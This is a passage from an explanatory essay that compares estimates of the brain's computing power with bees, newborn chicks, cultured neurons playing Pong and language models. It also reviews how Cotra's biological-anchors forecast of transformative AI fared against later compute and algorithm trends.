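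Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the comparison favoured the network because its designers built it for one task, while evolution shaped the bee for many. He argued that this could matter because bees also use their eyesight to detect movement and judge distance, which the network doesn't have to do, and can probably classify a wider range of images, including stylised ones. A bee that recognises the right picture may also sometimes fly elsewhere, so a bee that chooses correctly 60% of the time might be able to classify 90% of the pictures correctly.

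Shah's "wild guess" was that these advantages were worth a factor of about 50, which would reduce the ratio from 1,000 to 20. He thought this would still move the forecast to around 2045. Shor had already said that the bee's wider abilities were probably the largest source of bias in her comparison. She agreed that bees might cope with stylised images, since they can learn to sort abstract shapes by symmetry.

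Shah's correction doesn't depend on how many FLOPs the network uses, so it also applies to the direct count. Dividing 20 by 50 gives 0.4, so on these numbers the network has no advantage over the bee, and the argument for an earlier forecast no longer holds.

### How few neurons a bee may need

Later research on bees suggests that a third of the brain may be far too large a share, at least for simple patterns. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025) simulated how bees recognise patterns while flying past them. The model's eye takes in five overlapping views as it moves from left to right. Two layers of neurons process each view and pass the result to 50 lobula neurons, which combine the five views and send signals to a simplified mushroom body.

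The researchers trained the model to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. It was right at least 96% of the time when it scanned only the lower half of each pattern, as real bees do. When it stayed still, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did similarly poorly when it scanned the whole pattern, and its accuracy fell to 70% when it scanned three times as fast. The team then tested versions with fewer lobula neurons and found that 36 were enough to perform above chance on several tasks, including telling two human faces apart.

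In the University of Sheffield press release *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, co-author Lars Chittka calls the numbers of neurons "staggeringly small". The figure of 36 excludes the mushroom body, as well as the thousands of simulated light sensors and hundreds of neurons that process the image first. All the tests the model passed had only two options. It failed on patterns with differently angled bars in each of four quarters, although real bees can learn to tell such patterns apart.

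The model still needs little computation. The largest set of connections described for its visual layers links 625 neurons to 250, so processing five views takes 5 × 625 × 250, or about 8e5, multiplications and as many additions. Even if the rest of the model took a hundred times as much, the total would be below 2e8 FLOPs, less than a hundredth of what Shor attributed to a bee making one choice. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the task in Shor's estimate was harder. But the model shows how a bee could use fewer neurons by looking at a pattern piece by piece, which takes more time. Shor guessed both the time and the share of the bee's brain used for the task.

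### Learning from few examples

Shor thought that the bees' greatest advantage might be their sample efficiency, or how few examples or trials they need to learn a task. The bees began the tests after about 80 rewarded visits, while Lee and colleagues trained their network on 60,000 small practice tasks with at least 35 pictures each, more than 2 million pictures in total.

We can't infer an animal's brain FLOP/s from the number of trials it needs, because sample efficiency is a different quantity from compute. A learner that needs few examples may do a lot of computation on each one, for instance by going over it many times. It may also have inherited a brain already well suited to the task, and so need fewer examples without performing more operations per second.

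In the bee experiment, processing a picture during training takes roughly three times as many FLOPs as classifying it, because the network also has to adjust its weights. At 3e9 FLOPs per picture, training took at least 6e15 FLOPs. Shor estimates that a bee uses 2e10 FLOPs per visit, or 1.6e12 for 80 visits. The network therefore used nearly 4,000 times as much computation as the bee to learn the task, although it uses less than the bee to classify a picture once trained.

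This comparison assumes that the bee's training started when it entered the maze. If it started when the bee began to see, the result reverses, because two weeks of activity across the whole brain, at 1.3e10 FLOP/s, comes to 1.6e16 FLOPs, more than twice the network's total. Neither calculation includes the evolution that shaped the bee's brain. To compare learning fairly, researchers need an animal whose entire visual experience they can control.

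### Chicks raised with a single object

Newborn chicks can walk on their first day and do not need their parents, so researchers can control everything they see. In an earlier experiment, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one alone for a week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, rotating through 60 degrees on a screen. Chicks grow attached to such an object and stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed the object from new angles on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the opposite wall, and measured which one each chick spent more time near. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of angles, even though turning it could change the image more than replacing it with the other object.

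*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this with machine learning systems, which typically need thousands to millions of labelled images. But those systems usually learn from unrelated photographs, while a chick sees a continuous stream of images as it moves around, so the difference in learning could come from the data as well as the learner.

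To separate the two, Pandey, Wood and Wood trained artificial networks on what the chicks would have seen (*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, 2023). They rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and moved a virtual camera around inside. For each of the four versions of the chicks' environment, they recorded 80,000 images at ten per second, or just over two hours of viewing.

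They used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. These networks are reputed to need a lot of data because their designers build in few assumptions about how images are organised. The main version learned without labels. Training adjusted its weights so that images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other produced similar internal activity, since such images usually show the same thing.

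After training each network, Pandey and colleagues fixed its weights and added a simple classifier. They trained the classifier to tell the two objects apart from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, then tested it on the twelfth. The networks did as well as the chicks or better. They also matched the chicks when the classifier was trained on only one range of angles. Convolutional networks, which have more built-in assumptions about images, did better still.

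#### Whether the experience was equal

The chicks and the networks had the same surroundings but may not have learned from the same number of images. Pandey and colleagues note that there is no established way to count an animal's training images, and they suggest a rough conversion of one new image every 100 milliseconds. At that rate, a chick that sleeps half the time would see about 430,000 images on its first day and about 3 million in a week.

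The networks trained on 80,000 different images, less than a thirtieth of the chick's week of experience. They went through the full set 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, nearly three times the chick's experience. The number of different images is closer to what people usually mean by sample efficiency, while the number of presentations matters more for compute.

The networks also had the advantage of a classifier trained on labelled images of both objects. The chicks had no labels, but a version of the classifier without them still scored well above chance. The chicks could choose where to look, which gave them an advantage over the networks, whose images came in a fixed order. A chick's score, like a bee's, also depends on motivation, because a chick may recognise its object and still wander away.

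Pandey and colleagues compared recognition, not FLOPs, so their results provide little evidence about how much compute a chick's brain needs. But networks with three, six and nine layers performed about equally well, and only a one-layer network did worse, so extra computation did not help much beyond three layers. If a three-layer network can learn this task from a chick's experience, chicks' ability to learn it from one object is not a reason to think their brains have a lot of computing power.

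Even without earlier experience, a chick has the advantage of a visual system that evolution has organised. Neurons grown in a dish have far less of this inherited organisation, because they come from separated cells or stem cells and form new connections in the dish.

### Cultured neurons playing Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) introduced DishBrain, a system that connects living neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The researchers grew about a million cells on an array of electrodes. Some came from the cortex of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells.

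The computer signals the ball's position to the cells by stimulating one of eight electrodes. The choice of electrode depends on the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, depends on its distance. Activity in certain areas of the culture moves the paddle up or down. When the paddle hits the ball, the cells receive a short, regular burst of stimulation. When it misses, they receive four seconds of stimulation at random times and places, followed by a four-second pause.

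In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues compared these cultures with DQN, A2C and PPO, three widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the researchers allowed each algorithm 70. They trained 150 copies of each, starting from different random weights, and tried three kinds of input: an image of the game, the positions of the ball and paddle, and the position of the ball alone.

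The cultures achieved more hits per rally than any of the algorithms, whichever input the algorithms received. Only the cultures significantly increased their average number of hits from the first five minutes to the last 15. However, A2C and PPO outperformed the human cells in the first five minutes when the algorithms received the positions of the ball and paddle. A2C also had a larger share of long rallies than the human cells in the last 15 minutes when it received only the ball's position.

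Khajehnejad and colleagues continued training the versions of the three algorithms that received images, and all three passed the cultures' final scores after tens of thousands of games. The cultures needed hundreds of times fewer rallies to reach the same level.

#### Objections to the dish experiments

Much of the debate over the original paper has been about its language. Kagan and colleagues wrote that the cells displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior", and *Playing Brains*, a 2023 paper on the ethics of the system, discusses the problems this claim raises. The finding that cultures can adapt to a goal has been better received. *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, a 2025 review, includes the Pong experiment among the field's landmark demonstrations.

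For sample efficiency, the fairness of the comparison matters more than the word "sentient". The team includes researchers from Cortical Labs, the company that developed DishBrain, and several of the team's choices put the algorithms at a disadvantage. The networks that received positions had no hidden layers, which severely limits what they can learn. In the ball-and-paddle version, the input was the change in both positions since the previous frame. This shows which way the ball is moving but not where it is, whereas the cultures received the ball's location directly.

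The cultures may also have had more practice than the comparison suggests. The 24 cultures played 262 sessions, or about 11 each, while every copy of an algorithm started from scratch. If a culture retained anything from one session to the next, it had more than 70 rallies of experience.

The result also depends on the choice of algorithms. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only some of the possible settings, and that algorithms that build a model of the game may learn from fewer trials. They also tried an algorithm based on a theory of how brains learn, and it improved faster than the other three. The experiment therefore shows that these cultures needed fewer rallies than three particular algorithms with particular settings, but it does not establish a general limit on what software can learn from 70 rallies.

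#### The compute behind the game

If all the cells in a culture were neurons, Carlsmith's allowance for firing decisions would give it 1e8 to 1e12 FLOP/s. A network with four inputs and no hidden layers needs only a few dozen FLOPs to choose a move. Even the networks that received images, and eventually beat the cultures, ran on an ordinary quad-core processor. The cultures therefore look very inefficient in estimated FLOPs, although they look efficient in the number of rallies they used.

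That contrast does not show that the estimate is too high, because a culture may use very little of its capacity to play Pong. The cultures' quick improvement does not show that the estimate is too low, either. Their scores would be the same whether modelling each neuron took 1e2 or 1e6 FLOP/s. To narrow that range, researchers could simulate a culture with simple model neurons, connect the simulation to the same game and see whether it improves as much in 70 rallies. If it does, its FLOP/s would be enough for what the living cells do in this experiment.

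## Whole-brain estimates against the record of AI systems

AI systems do many of the things people do, and engineers can count the FLOPs those systems use. If a system matches people at a task with far less compute than an estimate attributes to the brain for that task, the estimate overstates how much compute the task requires, although that amount may still be sufficient. Forecasters have also used brain-compute estimates to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to check.

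### Speech recognition and translation

In 2016, Sandberg made an early comparison of this kind to test the physicist Lawrence Krauss's claim that a computer with the capabilities of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts of power. Sandberg calculated that efficient graphics processors could deliver about 1e22 FLOP/s on 10 terawatts. A single processor, which he put at roughly 1e11 FLOP/s, could already transcribe speech with some success. If the brain needed 1e22 FLOP/s, speech recognition would take up about 1e-11 of it, the equivalent of one neuron. He agreed that speech recognition uses only a small part of the brain, but thought the part could hardly be that small. Using his figure for a faster processor, 6.2e12 FLOP/s, raises the share to only about 60 neurons.

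In 2019, Drexler used similar comparisons to estimate the brain's computing power. He divided the compute of AI systems by his guesses about the share of the brain that does the same job. Speech recognition gave 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and translation gave 1e13. For the speech result to reach 1e15, the true share would have to be a thousandth of what he assumed. That is possible, since nobody has measured the share, but reaching 1e22 would require a much larger error.

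A program that needs little computation to do a human task is not always good evidence against an estimate of the brain's computing power. Sandberg notes that a computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, it performs 3.6e18 FLOPs in that hour, while the computer needs only about 10,000 comparisons. The difference is so large because people sort lists in slow, deliberate steps that use the brain very inefficiently. Speech is a fairer test, because children learn it early and people practise it constantly.

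### Running a language model

Language models make the comparison broader, since one system can converse, translate, write programs and answer questions. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. The compute needed to run it is therefore roughly

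FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with its weights open to anyone. It has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so each token takes 8.1e11 FLOPs. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives typical human speeds of 2.5 words per second for speaking and 4 for reading. At 4 tokens per second, Llama needs

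2 × 4.05e11 × 4 = 3.2e12 FLOP/s

This is about a third of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17, and about 1/300 of his best guess of 1e15.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Companies rarely publish the number of active parameters in their strongest models, but the formula can also be used to calculate model size from compute. The table shows how large a model would have to be for its compute to match a given estimate for the brain.

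| Tokens per second | Llama 3.1 405B, FLOP/s | Active parameters to reach 1e13 | To reach 1e15 | To reach 1e17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2e12 | 1.3e12 | 1.3e14 | 1.3e16 |
| 100 | 8.1e13 | 5e10 | 5e12 | 5e14 |

A model producing text as fast as people read would need more than a trillion active parameters to reach even the low end of the whole-brain estimates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a post about Cotra's forecast, includes a guess that OpenAI's GPT-5 has about 100 billion. The guess is weak evidence because it came from another AI system, which inferred it from GPT-5's price and speed. If it is right, GPT-5 needs less than 1e12 FLOP/s at that reading speed.

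The calculation ignores the extra work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move the parameters fast enough. It also ignores the hidden reasoning that recent models produce before they answer. A model of Llama's size that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem uses 8e15 FLOPs. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a person who solves the same problem in a minute uses 6e16 FLOPs if the whole brain is at work, or 6e15 if a tenth of it is, in which case the model's apparent advantage disappears.

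The comparison reverses for training. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 1e24 FLOPs in its first 32 years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that Google used 2.5e24 FLOPs to train PaLM, a language model released in 2022. That is more than the estimate gives for a person growing up, yet PaLM was far less capable than the models of 2026. Companies train a model once and run many copies, so they can spread the training compute over millions of users, but a claim about only the compute needed to run a model leaves out training.

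### How much work the models do

Llama 3.1 405B could not do everything people do with language, so its low compute doesn't show that 1e15 is too high for all of those tasks. More capable systems make a better test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long a human expert would take to do it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, cited METR's results as showing that AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through tasks that take hours, and were close to reaching tasks that take a full day.

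At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 3e19 FLOPs during an eight-hour task. A model of Llama's size could process about 36 million tokens before using that much. At 1e13 FLOP/s the limit falls to 360,000 tokens, and at 1e17 it rises to 3.6 billion. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own, can read and write millions of tokens during a long job, so it could exceed the lowest limit, but exceeding the highest would be much harder. A proper test would require the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and the success rate for the same model on the same tasks.

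This comparison also depends on the unknown share of the brain that a task uses. If Llama matched people at some language task, its 3.2e12 FLOP/s would equal the computing power of the part of the brain used for that task only if that part were 32% of a 1e13 FLOP/s brain, 0.3% of a 1e15 brain or 0.003% (about 3 million neurons) of a 1e17 brain. It is hard to believe that conversation uses only 3 million neurons, so the top of the range looks too high as a requirement for language tasks. The bottom of the range easily passes this test.

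Current systems also fall short of people in ways that limit the test. METR's tasks mostly involve software and machine learning, which are only a small part of what people do. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) reports that in METR's earlier tests of machine learning research, models from late 2024 did about as well as human researchers who had four hours. But extra time helped people much more than it helped the models. Models can now complete much longer tasks.

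Physical skills are harder to compare. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote that robots were much worse than human bodies and that basic tasks remained unsolved after decades of effort. These failures may be due to inadequate software, training data or robot bodies, so they do not show that movement needs more compute than anyone estimated.

### How Cotra turned a brain estimate into a date

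In her 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated when a company could afford to train a transformative model, one with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Her estimate depended on how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and how quickly that compute would become affordable.

She started from a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, because she judged the network designs of 2020 less sophisticated than the brain's. That gave 1e16 FLOPs per subjective second, the time in which a model processes as much information as a person does in one second. From the ratio of compute to parameters in existing networks, she inferred that such a model would have about 3e14 parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. She then estimated the cost of training it:

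training FLOPs = F × H × D

F is the 1e16 FLOPs per subjective second. D is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience, in subjective seconds, the model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. H may be a second or less for predicting the next word, but it might be years for learning to run a company.

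If D is 1e13 and H is 100 seconds, the formula gives 1e31 FLOPs. With a horizon of 1e9 seconds, about 32 years, it gives 1e38. Cotra considered H her biggest source of uncertainty. She combined short, medium and long horizons with three other biology-based estimates of training compute, which she called anchors. The table shows the medians and weights from Epoch AI's summary of her model.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOPs | Weight |
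|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain performs by age 32, with adjustments | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 1e37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

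Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all of these were far too low. The evolution anchor depends least on the human brain, because it assumes that an average ancestor performed as many FLOP/s as a nematode worm. The lifetime anchor depends on the human brain directly, but includes a large adjustment, so its median is 10,000 times the roughly 1e24 FLOPs that a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in 32 years.

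To estimate when this compute would become affordable, Cotra assumed that its price would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on a single training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

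### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued that the brain's compute is almost no help in predicting when AI will arrive. He wrote the piece as an invented dialogue with earlier forecasters, including Moravec. Yudkowsky gives Moravec's estimate for the brain as 1e13 operations per second, a tenth of the figure people usually quote. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to arrive, in about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed several years earlier, but human-level AI did not appear.

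Yudkowsky says that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the growth of computing power, but not the other two. Engineers will build AI by a different method from the one evolution used to build the brain, and their method will use computation differently. Yudkowsky compares this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI by asking when computers will be able to draw 20 watts.

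He also expected that AI would eventually need less computation than the brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can take few steps in sequence and must do many things in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence, and a sequential machine can imitate a parallel one more easily than the reverse. He dismissed the idea that evolution had found a nearly optimal design.

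The energy analogy is weaker than it looks. A computer that can run a faithful model of the brain has enough compute for the brain's tasks, but there is no similar reason to think a computer could do them on 20 watts. Knowing how much compute is sufficient still doesn't show when computers will do those tasks, because someone has to find the software or train it. Moravec's forecast supports Yudkowsky on that narrower point.

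Cotra's model includes training as the cost of finding the software. Epoch AI adds that training one enormous network is such a brute-force approach that the date it becomes affordable can serve as a soft upper bound on when AI will arrive, since a cheaper approach would make AI arrive earlier. The bound holds only if brute force works, and Yudkowsky doubted that. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop helping much at sizes not far beyond that of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

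Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against history. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, they reduced it about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers could then have reproduced any deep learning result of 2021 with 2006 techniques and fifty times as much compute, which he thought was obviously false. Later measurements support him on the size of the effect, because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed.

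### What happened after 2020

Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026, almost six years after it appeared. He credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would advance mainly through more compute, and with predicting spending and chip prices fairly well. But her median of 2050 had come to look about twenty years too late. By then, most forecasters were discussing dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January already seemed much too conservative.

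Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of image classifiers. They found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 network had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra thought progress would be slower on a harder and less clearly defined goal, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years, or about 30% a year. Epoch AI later put the improvement for language models and other leading systems at about 200% a year, which halves the compute needed in under eight months, so even the original 16 months would have been far too long. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

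Alexander attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements for the older image classification task but still had much to improve in the leading AI systems. Cotra had adjusted the number in the wrong direction.

The other large input is the growth of compute itself. Alexander cites measurements that the amount used for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, partly because companies let the runs go on longer, which Cotra's model had ignored. Multiplying this by the threefold gain from algorithms gives growth of 10.7-fold a year in effective compute, the amount that would be needed to get the same result with the older algorithms. Alexander says Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, had expected 3.6-fold. Crox gives Davidson's figure as 2.5-fold and the measured one as about 12-fold.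 Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5:

1.32 (price) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (algorithms) = 2.5

### Separating the brain figure from the rest

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much each error matters. The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, took about 1e23 FLOPs. Her medium-horizon anchor requires 3e34 FLOPs, 3e11 times as much. With the same estimate of the brain's compute, effective compute reaches that level in 29 years, in 2049, if it grows 2.5-fold a year, and in 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold a year.

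The table compares this with the effect of changing the brain figure by a factor of 100 in either direction, which covers Carlsmith's whole range. It assumes that a model that runs on a hundredth of the compute also has a hundredth of the parameters and needs a hundredth of the data, so training it takes 1/10,000 as much compute.

| Brain figure, FLOP/s | Algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute per year | Year the compute is reached |
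|---|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | As assumed | 2.5-fold | 2049 |
| 1e13 | As assumed | 2.5-fold | 2039 |
| 1e15 | As measured | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
| 1e17 | As measured, with measured growth in compute | 10.7-fold | 2035 |
| 1e15 | As measured, with measured growth in compute | 10.7-fold | 2031 |
| 1e13 | As measured, with measured growth in compute | 10.7-fold | 2027 |

These calculations are not forecasts, because they leave out the other anchors, Cotra's faster growth before 2025, and her limits on spending and progress. Growth may also slow, and Crox expects the current growth in training compute to become very hard to afford after about 2030. But the calculations show that correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the date by 14 years, more than lowering the brain figure a hundredfold does. The brain figure also matters less when growth is faster. A hundredfold error in it moves the date by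 about ten years at Cotra's growth rate, but by about four at the measured rate. Shor's proposal to bring the forecast forward because of her bee comparison would therefore have much less effect today.

Alexander similarly found that keeping only the human-brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changed the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that, even if the extremes happen to balance, there is little reason to trust the other anchors if the process that produced them could include one made up mostly of worms.

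The post also says that Cotra's estimate of the compute required for human-level AI was seriously wrong. That judgement is premature, because nobody will know the requirement until such a system exists. Its early arrival would not prove her wrong either, since faster growth in compute could bring the date forward even if her estimate was right.

The lifetime anchor, which has a median of 1e28 FLOPs, has been partly tested. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2020, it reaches about 5e29 FLOPs by the end of 2026, 50 times that median. Nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened yet, so the median was probably too low, unless existing models will have that effect once more people and businesses use them. However, 5e29 FLOPs is still only 1/200 of the short-horizon anchor, so the record cannot yet show whether any of the higher anchors is right.

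#### The horizon and the size of the model

Alexander thinks METR's results have ruled out a horizon of seconds, because AI systems already complete tasks that take people much longer. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. A model could learn mostly by predicting the next token and still complete a day's work. Cotra made this point in 2020, when she expected the horizon for training a customer service system to be much shorter than an average phone call. Learning to write sensible English would be a significant part of the training, and the system could often choose the right reply without looking ahead to the end of the call.

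Model size gives clearer evidence. Cotra's brain-based model has 3e14 parameters and runs at 1e16 FLOP/s. Llama 3.1 405B has about 700 times fewer parameters and, at reading speed, uses about 3,000 times less compute. If the strongest models of 2026 are closer in size to Llama than to Cotra's model, a system needs far less than 1e16 FLOP/s to finish many software tasks that take a skilled person hours. This suggests that her figure is too high for a growing share of paid work. It doesn't contradict her forecast, since she expected small models with short horizons to do more than 5% of that work.

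#### Forecasting without the brain

Forecasters have begun to work without a brain figure, as Crox did in his update of Davidson's model. He first put Epoch AI's growth rates into the model, which moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He then replaced the compute requirement by estimating that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and using the model's assumptions to extrapolate to 100%. This lowered the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOPs and, by itself, moved the date from 2040 to 2032. With both changes, the central forecast became late 2028.

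In this version, the lower requirement mattered slightly more than the faster growth. But the 2.5% is a judgement based on limited evidence, and so is the assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Crox used an uncertain measurement of what AI can already do in place of an uncertain comparison with the brain. His method has the advantage that it can be tested against later models. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, also dropped the biological anchors and used his own estimates of the compute required.

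#### Whether a new method arrived

Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a different way to build AI before Cotra's approach became affordable. Alexander writes that this had not happened by early 2026, and that larger training runs kept producing predictable improvements. The main exception he names is test-time compute, the practice of letting a model reason at length before it answers, which became important in 2024. He thinks its effect was too small to count as the change Yudkowsky meant.

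*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, although earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The post argues that reasoning at length made up for much of the difference, so companies were using computation in a new way, as Yudkowsky had predicted. A commenter replies that the gain was worth about two years of progress and will not continue for long, because extended reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Either way, a single FLOP/s figure for an AI system is now less meaningful, since the same model can use a thousand times more compute on one question than on another.

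### A forecast that depends on the running cost

The brain figure has more influence on forecasts of whether AI will be cheap to run. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to estimate a 0.4% chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Although they cited Carlsmith's report, they put the brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times his best guess. They gave an 80% chance that human-level AI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of this, and a 16% chance that the running cost would fall below $25 an hour.

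That cost depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. Carlsmith gives a 2020 price of $10,000 for 1e14 FLOP/s. At that price, chips that run constantly for five years cost about $2.30 an hour for 1e15 FLOP/s and $230,000 an hour for 1e20 FLOP/s. A reader who accepts the lower estimate would consider the target easy to meet, even without better hardware.

Their overall conclusion would still be pessimistic even if the running cost were certain to fall below $25 an hour, because the other nine probabilities multiply to 2.5%. The result would rise to about 5% if industry were also certain to make enough chips, which, like the running cost, depends partly on how much compute AI needs. The rest of their pessimism comes from algorithms, training, robots, regulation and the risk of war or other disruptions, and knowing the brain's FLOP/s would not resolve any of these.

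## Disagreements over which tests are adequate

Comparisons of brains and machines have not produced an agreed figure for the brain's computing power, partly because researchers disagree about what a model must reproduce and how much biological detail it needs. Some also doubt that FLOP/s is the right unit.

### What a model has to match

Carlsmith judges a model only by its performance. He defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. It doesn't matter how the system does the task or whether it is conscious. Drexler applied the same standard when he compared speech recognition systems with the brain. The main advantage of this standard is that it tests the claim directly, because an amount of computing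 power is enough for a task if a system with that much power can do it.

But the claim covers every task the brain can do, so success at one task supports only a small part of it. Learning new skills is one of those tasks, and a network with fixed weights leaves most of it out. The choice of tasks also affects how much of the brain a model has to replace. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, contains about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80% of the brain's total. A very small number of people lack one, and some reports describe their intelligence as nearly normal, though other researchers dispute these reports. Carlsmith does not lower his estimate on these grounds, because tasks such as calligraphy and neurosurgery probably depend on the cerebellum.

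Performance is hard to use as a standard for a single neuron or small circuit. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies small circuits in crustaceans, told Carlsmith that researchers can't tell which details matter until they know what a circuit is doing, and in most of the brain they don't know. Researchers therefore often try to make models match recorded activity instead. Baccus wants a retina model to predict a cell's responses as well as the cell's own repeated responses do, and the NeuroAI Turing Test checks whether a model resembles a brain as closely as another brain does. The reasoning is that a model that reproduced every signal a circuit sends would also reproduce the circuit's contribution to behaviour, even if nobody knew what that contribution was.

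Existing models match only part of the neural activity, and it is hard to judge how significant a partial match is. Carlsmith compares such a match to predicting a conversation from common sounds, changes in volume and turn-taking. Someone could predict a good deal this way without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Kording, who worked on the microprocessor study, made a similar point about simple models that describe 30% of the variance in V1's activity. He said one obvious fact about a computer can account for half the variance in its transistors' activity.

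Haspel and colleagues also want a model to predict what happens when an experimenter activates or silences a neuron, which recordings alone cannot show.

An invented circuit shows how these standards can conflict. An animal pulls back when something touches it. A touch sensor excites two neurons, A and B, and either one can make a motor neuron fire. Touches take up 1% of the recording, all the neurons are silent the rest of the time, and the recording is too slow to show which neuron fires first. Three models try to reproduce the circuit:

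- The shortcut model connects the sensor directly to the motor neuron and leaves out A and B.
- The chain model connects the sensor to A, A to B, and B to the motor neuron.
- The silent model has the right wiring, but its connections are too weak to make any neuron fire.

| | Pulls back when touched | Agreement with recordings of A and B | After silencing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Yes | – | Still pulls back |
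| Shortcut model | Yes | Has no A or B | Has no A to silence |
| Chain model | Yes | 100% of the time | No longer pulls back |
| Silent model | No | 99% of the time | Never pulls back |

The shortcut model can do the task while updating only one neuron, compared with three in a full model. The chain model does the task and matches the recordings, but gives the wrong answer when A is silent. Correcting its wiring would take almost no extra computation, so a stricter standard does not always raise the estimate.

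Marder's work provides a real example in the stomachs of crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters, where about 30 neurons produce rhythms that control muscles. Models made of single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons reproduce these rhythms well, and Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate them without modelling neurons at all. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce very similar rhythms. Many of these versions are equally good by the standard of performance.

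However, Marder pointed out that the circuit's biological mechanisms also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot do. A model could therefore pass a test of steady rhythms but fail when the animal needs to change rhythm, so even someone who cares only about performance needs a complete description of the task, including these changes.

### How much detail to presume

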